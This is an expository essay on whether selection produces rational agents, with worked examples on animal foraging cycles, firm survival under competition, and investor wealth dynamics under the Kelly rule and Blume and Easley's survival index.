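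Animals in the same state can also make choices that form a cycle, because their states may change in the future. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that an option can affect a choice without being taken, because it provides insurance against a run of bad luck.

A small example shows how this can happen. An animal must eat at least once in two days and can hide safely once it has eaten. Feeding place A has no predators but provides food only half the time. Place B provides food 70 percent of the time, but predators kill 5 percent of visitors. Place C always provides food, but predators kill 6 percent of visitors. The same places are open on both days.

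If only A and B are open, the animal should start at B, which gives it an 85 percent chance of survival, compared with 83 percent for starting at A and moving to B after a bad day. If only B and C are open, it should start at C, which gives 94 percent, compared with 93 percent for starting at B and moving to C if necessary. If only A and C are open, it should start at A and keep C in reserve, which gives 97 percent, compared with 94 percent for starting at C. The animal thus picks B over A, C over B and A over C, because A is a good place to start only when C is available as a fallback.

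### Redescribing the options

Huneman and Martens reply that the animal in their food example is not inconsistent. They borrow a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. He then offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, and you decide to stay at home. The offer of cocaine reversed your choice between the other two options only because you learned something about your host from it. The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura analyse the case by distinguishing objects of choice from objects of preference. You had three things to choose from, but your preferences concern four: tea in a respectable house, tea in a house with cocaine, cocaine, and staying at home.

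The same step works for the foraging animal. Its preferences concern whole sequences of meals, and it ranks them by total energy:

1. C, then B twice: 34
2. B four times: 32
3. A: 20
4. C, then nothing: 18

This is a single stable ranking, and the animal always picks the highest-ranked sequence available. When B becomes available alongside A and C, the animal switches from the fourth sequence to the first. A similar solution works for the feeding places, since starting at A with C in reserve is a different plan from starting at A with only B in reserve.

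Redescribing the options restores consistency but makes it much less informative. Three options form three pairs, which allow eight possible patterns of choice if the animal is never indifferent. Transitivity rules out two of them, the two cycles. With five options, it rules out all but 120 of 1,024 patterns. If A offered alongside B counts as a different option from A offered alongside C, transitivity rules out none. According to the University of Bristol, if fruits take different times to handle, we cannot tell from someone's preference for an orange over a banana and a banana over an apple whether she should prefer the orange to the apple.

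A defender of consistency can also redescribe choices too freely. Huneman and Martens mention shoppers who prefer a $150 television to a $200 one, but choose the $200 one when the shop also has a set for $500. A defender could say that the $500 set changed the shoppers' beliefs about televisions, or that owning the middle model is a different experience from owning the most expensive one. Without independent evidence, such explanations fit any choice.

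The redescription of the foraging animal is better supported than this because energy and eating times can both be measured. It implies that the cycle should vanish if an experimenter makes all the eating times equal. That prediction comes from knowing how the animal feeds, not from the axioms alone. The selection argument therefore supports the claim that choices are consistent when options are described by their consequences for fitness. The same choices may look inconsistent to an observer who classifies the options by their appearance.

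### The cost of computation

Some violations have no obvious benefit to the animal. Wild rufous hummingbirds prefer the flower with less variable nectar when choosing between two, but the one with intermediate variation when choosing among three. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces violations of transitivity in a worm's choices among odours to how single sensory neurons work. But transitivity seems to hold most of the time. According to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, analyses of many human and animal datasets found relatively few violations.

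Huneman and Martens explain how selection could produce such behaviour as a by-product. Exact calculation uses time and energy, so a quick rule that is usually right can do better than a slower one that never errs. Suppose the best choice on each occasion is worth 100 units of energy. A careful rule always finds it but uses 3 units, leaving 97. A quick rule uses half a unit and errs 5 percent of the time, losing 20 units with each error. It leaves 98.5 on average, so selection favours it despite its errors.

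A rule can also fail because the animal is outside the conditions in which the rule evolved. The hummingbirds' ancestors may have chosen mostly between two flowers, and so never evolved a way to choose among three. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, stress that selection depends on how a rule affects reproductive success, so a good rule can produce bad decisions as a side effect.

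Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, tested an explanation of this kind with starlings. The birds chose between options with different chances of a delayed reward, and in some cases learned early whether the reward was coming. Although they couldn't use this information, they developed a preference for an option with a lower chance of reward if they learned the outcome immediately after choosing. The effect disappeared when they learned it just before the outcome. Vasconcelos and colleagues calculate that the preference would maximise gains if the birds could act on what they learned. For example, a predator that finds out early that its prey will escape can abandon the chase and start another.

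Explaining biases by past environments or the mental effort of choosing well is risky because one can nearly always imagine an environment in which a given mistake would have been beneficial. Huneman and Martens take this point from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The starling experiment reduces the risk by varying the timing of the information, but explanations of many biases lack even that support. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* suggests that seemingly irrational choices may be adaptive, but leaves to future studies whether the monkeys' biases operate in the wild and how much they affect fitness.

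The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reject the axioms of rational choice as the standard for evolved minds. Mathematicians and economists developed their rules for recent purposes, such as science and managing large markets, which played no part in shaping the human mind. Cosmides and Tooby would judge reasoning by how well it solves the problem it evolved to solve, with the information available at the time.

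In one of Cosmides and Tooby's examples, people do badly when a probability problem gives them percentages, such as the percentage of trees in an orchard that are apple trees and the percentage of each kind that has red fruit. They do much better with counts. If 5 of the 50 trees with red fruit are apple trees, most people see that a tree with red fruit has a 10 percent chance of being an apple tree. Human ancestors encountered counts, while percentages are a recent invention. Cosmides and Tooby also found that people who fail to test an abstract rule of the form "if P, then Q" do better when the rule concerns a social contract that someone might have broken.

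These findings help explain when people reason well. But a mind that passes this test can still violate transitivity whenever its ancestors lost nothing by doing so. Arguing that such a mind is well adapted therefore does not support premise 4.

### When selection lowers average fitness

Premise 4 also assumes that a way of choosing has a definite fitness. Under frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are, and the average fitness of the population can fall as selection proceeds.

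Paternotte gives the example of selfish types that displace altruists. Suppose each selfish individual would have 2 offspring on its own. Each altruist gives up 0.2 offspring to provide benefits worth 0.6, spread evenly over the population. If a share p of the population is altruistic, then

altruists have 1.8 + 0.6p offspring,

selfish individuals have 2 + 0.6p offspring.

Selfish agents always have 0.2 higher fitness than altruists, so their share grows until altruists disappear. Average fitness is 2 + 0.4p, where p is the share of altruists, so it falls from 2.4 when everyone is altruistic to 2 when nobody is, even though selection favours the type with more offspring at every step.

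This seems to conflict with the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. On a simple reading, the theorem implies that selection always raises average fitness. Paternotte explains that later interpreters limited this claim to a fixed environment. An individual's environment includes the other members of the population, so selection changes it. In the example, each individual's environment gets worse as there are fewer altruists to provide benefits.

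Okasha separates the idea that evolved organisms behave like agents with goals from the idea that natural selection itself does. He finds the second much harder to defend, and Wilson reports that he found no general theoretical justification for claiming that selection maximises fitness. The altruism example is compatible with individual rationality, since every selfish individual does the best it can given what the others do. It shows only that a population of successful maximisers can be worse off than the population it replaced.

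Types can even beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* reports that yeast cells carrying a virus evolved into populations that were less fit than their ancestors. Selection acted on both the viruses within each cell and the cells. An observer who watched only a short part of this history could have concluded that the yeast was steadily improving.

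### Wants for food and status instead of offspring

Preferences help an animal adapt to unfamiliar gambles, as Robson argued. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* adds that humans face so many kinds of interaction that fixed responses would require a separate strategy for each.

People and other animals want food, sex, safety and status, often with no thought of offspring, even though the simplest preference selection could instil would be a desire for as many offspring as possible. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels explained these wants by the limits of what creatures know. A creature that fully understood how each act affected its number of offspring would need only the desire for offspring, and an extra liking for food would just make it eat too much. Real creatures understand these effects poorly, and selection can compensate by giving them a direct desire for things that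 helped their ancestors reproduce.

An individual has too few births in one lifetime to learn from, as in Robson and Robalino's example. Suppose one diet leads to 2 offspring on average and another to 2.2, and the variance of offspring number equals its mean. An observer would have to compare about 420 individuals on each diet for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

A creature with these wants may satisfy every axiom of rational choice. It can rank meals, mates and positions in the group in one stable order and choose accordingly. But it maximises the satisfaction of its wants rather than its fitness, and satisfying them can do less for its fitness when conditions change. A taste for sugar is more useful to an ape living among fruit trees than to a person living near a supermarket. Accurate beliefs do not remove the problem, because a person who knows that sugar harms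 her may still want it.

The same reasoning can explain generosity towards strangers. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* describes a simulation in which individuals evolved to be generous even in one-off encounters that nobody else could learn about. They had only unreliable signs of whether they would meet a partner again, and mistaking a lasting partner for a stranger was worse than the reverse. If an individual loses 10 units by losing a lasting partner and 1 unit by being generous to a stranger, generosity is the better choice whenever the chance of meeting again is above 1 in 11. Someone who follows this policy will usually be generous to people she never sees again.

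Selection could produce this behaviour in agents that calculate the odds or in agents that simply want to treat others well. The latter would treat respect as a reason to act, and their desire could have evolved because respecting others usually benefited them.

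## Competition among firms and the case for profit maximisation

Firms have no offspring, so selection among them works through money. Profitable firms can expand, while a firm that keeps losing money eventually cannot pay for its inputs. Economists have cited this process to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, even though few managers make the calculations that economic theory describes.

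Blume and Easley distinguish two ways losses could force a firm out of the market. Losses drain its retained earnings, the past profits it has kept to finance its operations. A firm with $10 million of retained earnings that loses $1 million a year can last ten years. Losses can also cut off outside capital, because investors avoid firms with poor results. This could remove a firm much sooner, but only if investors can tell which firms will do badly.

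### Profit relative to actual rivals

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that the aim of maximising profit does not tell a manager what to do when the future is uncertain, and he did not claim that firms maximise profit. Each course of action has a range of possible results, and these ranges overlap. If one project has a higher average profit and another has a smaller spread, neither is the "maximum", so the manager needs another criterion to choose between them.

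Alchian had met this problem as an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) reports that Alchian found an average error of 25 percent in the usual formulas for predicting the labour needed to build 1,000 aeroplanes. He concluded that such forecasts could justify choosing one programme over another only if the two differed by more than the likely error.

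In Alchian's theory, a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its reasoning. To make a profit, it only has to be better than its actual rivals. Suppose the best possible method would cost $8 per unit, but the three firms in an industry produce at $10, $11 and $12. If the price settles at $10.50, the first firm survives and grows, although it wastes $2 on every unit. Alchian compares this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf.

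Luck can also decide who survives. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing and, if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would remain after a thousand years. Surviving for a hundred years therefore does not prove that a firm was well managed, unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

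In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) draw a more favourable conclusion from Alchian's theory. They treat a firm's survival as some evidence that it is relatively efficient, and suggest that apparently wasteful layers of decision-making may protect a firm from its employees' biases. Borel's coin-tossers weaken this inference, and so does the fact that selection acts on whole firms, since a firm with a good product can survive despite a wasteful bureaucracy.

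Alchian was mainly interested in prediction. Suppose half the firms in an industry employ ten workers per machine, the other half employ six, and no firm ever changes its method. If wages rise, costs go up most at the firms with ten workers, and more of them close. The average number of workers per machine falls, just as it would if managers had deliberately replaced workers with machines. An economist can predict the change without assuming that any manager thinks about it.

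In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that budget limits alone can have a similar effect on consumer demand. Suppose many households each have $100 and spend a random amount of it on bread, with every amount equally likely. They spend $50 on average, which buys 50 loaves at $1 each or 25 at $2. Demand falls as the price rises, as it would among rational consumers, although nobody has chosen rationally and no household has disappeared. Orderly behaviour in a whole market is therefore weak evidence for conclusion A, which concerns the individual agents.

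### The stronger claims of Enke and Friedman

In a 1951 passage quoted by Blume and Easley, Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke argued that if firms compete actively, only those that have optimised "almost or completely", through luck or skill, will survive in the long run. Doing better than existing rivals would not be enough. In the example above, this requires a firm to discover the $8 method and expand until the price falls close to $8. The firm that produces at $10 then makes losses and closes. Enke limited his claim to competitive industries and excluded isolated monopolies.

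Milton Friedman used the argument in 1953 to defend economic method. He compared businessmen to billiard players, who make good shots without doing the mathematics. A business whose behaviour happens to fit profit maximisation will prosper and expand, whether the behaviour comes from habit, chance or anything else. Other businesses will tend to lose resources, and only money from outside can keep them going. Friedman concluded that economists could accept profit maximisation as a summary of the conditions for survival.

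The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profits, economists should start from selection. They could then work out when it leads to profit maximisation.

Selection may not favour profit maximisation in an industry where each firm is large enough to affect the others. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm can improve its chances relative to its rivals through "spiteful" behaviour, which lowers its own profit but lowers theirs by more. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If each produces 4 units, the price is 4, each earns 16, and neither could earn more by changing its output alone. If one firm raises its output to 5, the price falls to 3, and that firm earns 15 while its rival earns 12. If selection removes whichever firm earns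 less, the firm that raised its output survives, even though it reduced its own profit.

### Selection at fixed prices

Sidney Winter, and later Winter with Richard Nelson, formally modelled the process that Friedman had described. Firms in these models grow by reinvesting their profits. Blume and Easley explain that Nelson and Winter keep prices fixed and give every firm the same technology, so one decision rule always earns the highest return. The capital of firms that use that rule then grows faster than the capital of other firms, as in the replicator equation.

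Nelson and Winter recognised the problem that decision rules might rank differently in different market conditions. Later models relax the assumptions in two ways, by making earnings random and by letting prices respond to output.

### Dividends and bankruptcy

When earnings are random, the firm with the highest expected profit is not necessarily the most likely to survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm whose earnings fluctuate around an average. The firm adds its earnings to its capital, and its manager can pay dividends from that capital. If the capital reaches zero, the firm goes bankrupt. They define profit as the expected present value of the dividends, because earnings that never leave the firm bring its owners no return.

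A dollar kept in the firm reduces the risk of bankruptcy, but the benefit shrinks as reserves grow. Above a certain level of capital, another dollar in reserve adds less than a dollar to the firm's value. A manager who maximises profit therefore pays out everything above that level, so the firm's capital never exceeds a fixed ceiling. Each time capital reaches the ceiling, a run of losses may use it all up before it returns there. Dutta and Radner prove that, because a profit-maximising firm faces this risk again and again, it is practically certain to fail eventually.

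A firm that pays a steady dividend smaller than its average earnings can escape this fate, because its reserves tend to grow without limit. Let m be its average yearly earnings, s their variance, w the yearly dividend and y the initial capital. If w is less than m, the firm's probability of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

Suppose earnings average $10 million a year with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The profit-maximising ceiling on capital is about $84 million. A firm that starts with this much capital and follows the profit-maximising policy is worth $200 million to its owners and lasts about 120 years on average. If it instead pays out $8 million a year, it is worth only about $134 million but has a 57 percent chance of never failing.

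Investors would prefer the first firm, but Dutta and Radner argue that the second can still raise money, because a firm only has to offer investors the return they can get elsewhere. If other firms offer dividends worth $1.20 for each dollar invested, a firm whose technology could yield $1.50 can attract funds without maximising profit. Some firms that value survival will then open in every period. As the maximisers fail and the longest-lived firms accumulate, the share of maximisers among existing firms approaches zero.

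Dutta and Radner find that the market selection hypothesis holds in their model only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Competition for funds would then force every firm to offer the highest possible return. If copying takes any time, some firms can pursue other aims.

The result concerns the very long run, and a firm that lasts 120 years on average can dominate its industry for generations. The model also leaves out takeovers. A buyer could profit by acquiring the cautious firm and paying out its excess reserves. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that this threat could limit how much such firms accumulate, depending on how expensive takeovers are.

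### Prices that respond to output

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) model markets without random shocks, in which prices depend on what firms produce. Each firm has one owner, who consumes part of the revenue and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next period. Firms cannot borrow or sell shares. Blume and Easley prove that if all owners are equally patient, a firm that maximises profit drives out any firm whose return on investment is persistently lower.

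The condition about patience is necessary because a firm's growth depends on both its return and the share of revenue that its owner reinvests. If an efficient firm turns each dollar of inputs into $1.20 of revenue and its owner reinvests 90 percent, its capital grows by 8 percent per period. A less efficient firm that turns each dollar into $1.16, but whose owner reinvests 95 percent, grows by about 10 percent and eventually takes over the market.

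A badly run firm can also survive if nobody else makes its product. As the firm shrinks, its product becomes scarce and the price rises until even this firm makes money.

In a stable steady state, where the firms' capital no longer changes, the surviving firms all maximise profit and the economy is efficient. But the economy may never reach a steady state. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, one firm makes mostly good x and another makes mostly good y. Consumers want the two goods together, somewhat like left and right shoes. If the firm that makes x has too much capital, it produces too much x, the price of x collapses and the firm makes a loss. The other firm profits and then overproduces y in turn.

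These swings die out if prices respond mildly, but continue indefinitely if a 1 percent rise in the quantity of one good relative to the other lowers its relative price by more than about 2.5 percent. When the fall is 4 percent, the firm that makes x would have 53 percent of the capital in the steady state. If it starts with 60 percent, its share in the next five periods is 40, 81, 33, 91 and 51 percent. Both firms maximise profit in every period, but capital is almost always misallocated.

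Such swings can even favour inefficient firms. Blume and Easley add two firms with less specialised technologies, firms 3 and 4 in the table. These are inefficient because dividing the same inputs between firms 1 and 2 can always produce more. For example, if firm 1 gets 26 percent of the inputs and firm 2 gets 74 percent, together they make as much x per unit of input as firm 4, and 0.76 units of y instead of 0.7.

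To see why the inefficient firms can still win, suppose that x sells for 2 and y for 0.2 in one period, and that these prices are reversed in the next. Inputs cost 1 per unit, and firms reinvest all their revenue.

| Firm | Output of x per unit of input | Output of y per unit of input | Growth factor when x is dear | Growth factor when y is dear | Growth factor over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
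| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.30 | 2.01 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.83 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 1.46 | 1.08 |

Firms 1 and 2 do very well in one period and very badly in the other. A firm's long-run growth depends on the product of its growth factors in the two periods, as it does for a population that faces aggregate risk, so the mixed output of firms 3 and 4 gives them an advantage. In Blume and Easley's simulations, the firms' own output determines prices. When a 1 percent rise in one good's relative quantity lowers its relative price by more than about 8.6 percent, only firms 3 and 4 remain in the long run. A newcomer with firm 1's technology then loses its capital, even if it starts with a third of all capital.

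If firms 1 and 2 merged, they could divide their joint capital correctly and would drive out the other two. Without a merger, the market does not produce this division because each firm can invest only in itself. The example also depends on unusually rigid demand, and Blume and Easley do not estimate how common such markets are. The example disproves the general claim that reinvested profits always lead to efficient production.

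A capital market could correct the problem, since investors who foresaw the swings would move their money out of a firm before its price collapsed. But investors with perfect foresight would never have funded an inefficient firm, so selection would have no inefficient firms to remove. If some investors have mistaken expectations, they can keep inefficient firms in business until their own money runs out, so the survival of firms then depends on selection among investors.

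### Differences in productivity

If selection were fast and thorough, firms that make the same product would have similar productivity. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey of productivity research reports large differences even within narrowly defined industries. In American manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes almost twice as much with the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile.

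Part of this gap may reflect differences in prices, product quality or unmeasured inputs. The rest is compatible with selection if inefficient plants keep opening as old ones close, or if plants take a long time to fail. That remainder is hard to reconcile with Enke's claim that only firms close to the optimum survive, unless most plants in these industries are still in the process of failing.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan estimated in 2001 how much selection contributed to the growth of American manufacturing productivity between 1977 and 1987. About half of the growth came from improvements within plants that stayed open, which is learning or design in the terms used earlier. About a quarter came from output shifting between continuing plants, and another quarter from new plants replacing less productive ones that closed. In a later study of American retailing in the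 1990s, they attributed nearly all productivity growth to new shops replacing old ones. The strength of selection thus varies greatly between industries, though these estimates are now decades old.

### Whether firms replicate

Selection can accumulate improvements only if successful behaviour persists or spreads. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. When managers cannot work out the best policy, they copy the visible practices of successful firms, such as usual markups, accounting ratios and advertising policies. Since they cannot be sure which practices caused the success, they may copy the wrong ones. They also copy imperfectly, and Alchian notes that a mistake can turn out to be an improvement that others copy.

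Firms can also search for better methods by trial and error. Alchian compares such a firm to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can crawl to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. In a changing market, the firm also cannot tell whether its latest profit came from a new method or from new conditions.

The economist Edith Penrose criticised the biological analogy in 1952. Levallois reports that she and later critics considered it a serious weakness that Alchian had identified nothing like genes to keep a firm's behaviour stable over time. Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on the analogy. This is true of his wage example, where it is enough that some firms close. But Friedman's argument requires a decision rule to stay in use long enough to benefit from the profits it brings.

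Retained capital provides only part of this stability, because a new manager can take over the capital and change the rule. Suppose capital under a good rule grows by 5 percent a year, while capital under other rules stays constant. If managers switch 5 percent of the capital under the good rule to other rules each year, the amount under the good rule is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975. It therefore shrinks by 0.25 percent a year, even though the good rule is the most profitable every year.

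## Which investors keep their wealth in a market

An investor who reinvests her own money keeps applying the same decision rule to it, whereas a firm's rule can change when a new manager takes over. Selection among investors therefore acts on their shares of total wealth. As in the replicator equation, an investor's share grows if her wealth, after spending, grows faster than the average.

Most models of this process use Arrow securities, each of which pays $1 if a particular state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. Markets are complete if traders can buy such a security, or build one from other assets, for every possible state. A coin toss needs only two, one that pays on heads and one that pays on tails. Someone who holds both is certain to receive $1, so the two prices add up to $1 if we ignore interest.

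### The Kelly rule

Suppose an investor puts a share a of her wealth into heads claims at a price of p each, and the rest into tails claims at 1 − p. Her wealth then changes by a factor of a/p after heads and (1 − a)/(1 − p) after tails. If heads has probability q, the logarithm of her wealth grows per toss by an average of

q · ln(a/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

The geometric mean growth of an investor's wealth is highest when the fraction of wealth placed on each state, a, equals that state's probability, q, whatever the prices are. This is the Kelly rule, named after John Kelly, who studied repeated betting in 1956.

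Prices also cancel out when two investors are compared. If the coin is fair, an accurate investor splits her wealth equally between heads and tails. A mistaken investor who believes that heads has probability 0.6 puts 60 percent of his wealth on heads and 40 percent on tails. Her wealth relative to his changes by a factor of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 after heads and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 after tails. One head and one tail together raise the ratio by about 4.2 percent, so its natural logarithm grows by an average of 0.0204 per toss. If they start with equal wealth, she typically has a thousand times as much as he does after about 340 tosses.

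Kelly took the odds as given, but in an asset market they depend on how everyone invests. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that selection still favours the highest expected growth of wealth share. If one investor's rule always has the highest expected growth, that investor eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if she were the only one trading. An investor has the highest expected growth if she follows the Kelly rule with correct probabilities and saves at least as large a share of her wealth as anyone else.

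Rabah Amir and colleagues found a similar rule in 2005 for assets more complicated than Arrow securities. As Blume and Easley describe it, an investor following the rule divides her money among assets in proportion to each one's expected share of total payoffs. If everyone reinvests the same fraction of their winnings, she drives out investors who follow other simple rules, unless they too end up holding the market as a whole.

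### How a rational investor can lose to a mistaken one

An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would follow the Kelly rule. Other utility functions also satisfy the axioms but can lead to slower growth in wealth.

Suppose the mistaken investor owns nearly all the wealth, so that a heads claim costs about $0.60 and a tails claim about $0.40. A bold investor who knows the coin is fair then enters the market. Her utility is her wealth raised to the power 2/3, which gives her a coefficient of risk aversion of 1/3, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. Both investors reinvest everything.

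To maximise her expected utility, the bold investor puts 31 percent of her wealth on heads and 69 percent on the underpriced tails claims. Her expected return is 12 percent per toss, but her wealth is multiplied by 0.51 after heads and by 1.73 after tails, so it typically shrinks by about 6 percent per toss. The mistaken investor's wealth hardly changes, so he drives her out of the market, even though her beliefs are correct and she obeys every axiom.

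This result depends on both investors saving the same share of their wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper most. A trader's patience is their discount factor, the weight they give to next period's utility relative to current utility.

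Letting investors choose how much to save can reverse the outcome for the bold investor. Suppose both investors have a discount factor of 0.8. The mistaken investor then saves 80 percent of his wealth each period, while the bold investor saves 90 percent because she finds the returns so attractive. Her extra saving outweighs the damage from her risky portfolio, so her wealth typically grows by about 6 percent per toss relative to his.

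### The survival index

*The Market Selection Hypothesis* (Beker, 2016) sets out Sandroni's result for complete markets. If all traders have the same discount factor and some eventually make accurate predictions, those traders survive and the market drives out the rest. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to any Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. In such allocations, survival depends only on traders' discount factors and beliefs.

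In complete markets, traders who expect different futures can trade consumption in one future for consumption in another. The mistaken trader is certain that 60 percent of tosses will be heads in the long run, so he sells his consumption in every future where the proportion is 50 percent and buys consumption in futures where it is 60 percent. Because the coin is fair, the long-run proportion will be 50 percent, and he will have sold his consumption in that future.

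The formal argument starts from how each trader plans her consumption. For every possible history of tosses up to period t, she chooses consumption c so that

βᵗ · P(history) · u′(c)

is proportional to the price of consumption after that history. Here β is her discount factor, P her own probability for the history, and u′(c) her marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more consumption. All traders face the same price, so it cancels when we divide one trader's condition by another's:

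u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = k · (β₁/β₂)ᵗ · P₁(history) / P₂(history)

where k is a constant. In the long run the logarithm of the right-hand side grows per period by s₁ − s₂, where each trader's s is

s = ln β − I

and I is the relative entropy of her beliefs from the truth. If state j has probability q(j) and she thinks it has probability b(j), then

I = Σ q(j) · ln(q(j)/b(j))

This is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) call s the survival index and prove that any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes.

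The proof also shows why attitudes to risk do not appear in the index. If s₁ is greater than s₂, the marginal utility of trader 2 grows without limit relative to that of trader 1. The model assumes that the economy's total output is bounded, so trader 1's consumption is bounded too, and her marginal utility cannot fall to zero. Trader 2's marginal utility must therefore rise to infinity, which means that his consumption falls to zero. This holds for any utility function whose marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, although the shape of the function affects how fast his consumption falls.

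The table gives the index for three traders who bet on a fair coin.

| Trader | Discount factor | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and patient | 0.98 | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |
| Mistaken (heads 0.6) and patient | 0.98 | −0.0202 | 0.0204 | −0.0406 |
| Accurate and impatient | 0.95 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |

If all three trade, only the accurate and patient trader survives. Without her, the mistaken trader outlasts the impatient one because he gains more by saving than he loses on bad bets. With logarithmic utility, he typically has a thousand times the impatient trader's wealth after about 650 tosses, and the price of a heads claim approaches $0.60 instead of the correct $0.50. An accurate trader needs a discount factor of at least about 0.960 to survive against the mistaken trader.

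Every trader in these models maximises expected utility, so selection acts only on differences in patience and in the accuracy of their beliefs. The results therefore support the strongest of the three standards of rationality, expected utility maximisation with correct beliefs, but only among equally patient traders. They do not show what happens to traders who break the axioms.

### Prices as averages of beliefs

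If traders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, the price of a claim equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose the accurate and mistaken traders have equal wealth. A heads claim then costs $0.55. If the coin lands heads, the mistaken trader's share of wealth rises from 50 percent to 54.5 percent (0.5 × 0.6/0.55), and the price rises to about $0.555.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes the market as a Bayesian learner, with wealth shares in place of probabilities, because this kind of selection has the same form as Bayes' rule. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) derives the replicator equation from the same kind of market. A trader's growth factor is the probability she gave to the state that occurred, and the average growth factor is the market's probability for it.

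Selection cannot make prices more accurate than the best trader's beliefs. If two traders think that a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and 0.7, the price approaches 0.6 and stays wrong. If two traders are equally wrong in opposite directions, the price never settles. Suppose the first trader believes the probability is 0.4 and the second believes it is 0.6. Each head raises the second trader's wealth relative to the first's by half, and each tail lowers it by a third, which exactly cancels the gain from a head. The ratio therefore wanders at random, and each trader at times owns nearly everything, so the price moves back and forth between about $0.40 and $0.60.

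An accurate but less patient trader can have the same survival index as several mistaken ones. Blume and Easley show that she may still vanish if there are four or more states and her beliefs lie between those of the others. She gains on all of them at once only while the observed frequency of every state stays close to its probability. With two or three states, chance deviations from the expected counts keep returning to near zero, but with four or more they eventually stay away from zero.

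All these results assume the true probabilities do not depend on who holds the wealth. Norman gives a two-state example where they do. One trader thinks state 0 has probability 0.6, and the other thinks state 1 does. The true probability of each state is 0.6 when the market's average belief favours it and 0.4 otherwise. A trader who gains an early lead in wealth therefore makes her own belief true, and on average she goes on to take over the market.

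### How long selection takes

Selection against a small error in probability is slow because the relative entropy of the error is very small. For a fair coin, the relative entropy is about twice the square of the error, so halving the error makes selection about four times slower.

| Believed probability of heads | Log wealth lost per toss | Tosses until the gap is a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 14 |
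| 0.7 | 0.087 | 79 |
| 0.6 | 0.0204 | 338 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 1,375 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | about 34,500 |

In a stock market, an investor with inaccurate beliefs can take longer than a lifetime to fall far behind. Suppose annual returns on shares follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and an investor overestimates the average return by 2 points. The relative entropy between the true distribution and his beliefs is 0.02² / (2 × 0.2²) = 0.005 per year. With logarithmic utility, he typically takes about 139 years to lose half of his wealth relative to an accurate, equally patient rival. After 139 years, he still has about a 28 percent chance of being ahead through luck.

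Higher risk aversion slows the process further because the investors bet less against each other. If both have a coefficient of 3 instead of 1, the halving takes about 416 years. A trader who makes a mistake of this size will usually retire or die long before the market removes him, and his heirs may invest differently.

### Markets in which mistaken traders survive

In incomplete markets, accurate traders may be unable to bet against mistaken ones. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders who can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money every period. The accurate trader knows this, but the other is an optimist who always expects the asset to triple his money. Both have a coefficient of risk aversion of 1/2, so they save more when they expect higher returns. The accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths of his.

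After the asset pays off, her wealth has halved and his has fallen by a quarter. The ratio of his wealth to hers therefore grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, she has less than 2 percent of their joint wealth after ten periods. In a complete market, she could profit from his mistake by selling him claims that pay only if the asset triples the money.

Blume and Easley describe their example as contrived, and the effect depends on how expected returns affect saving. A trader with logarithmic utility saves the same share of her wealth whatever return she expects. Blume and Easley cite Sandroni's point that, even in incomplete markets, selection favours traders who have both logarithmic utility and correct beliefs.

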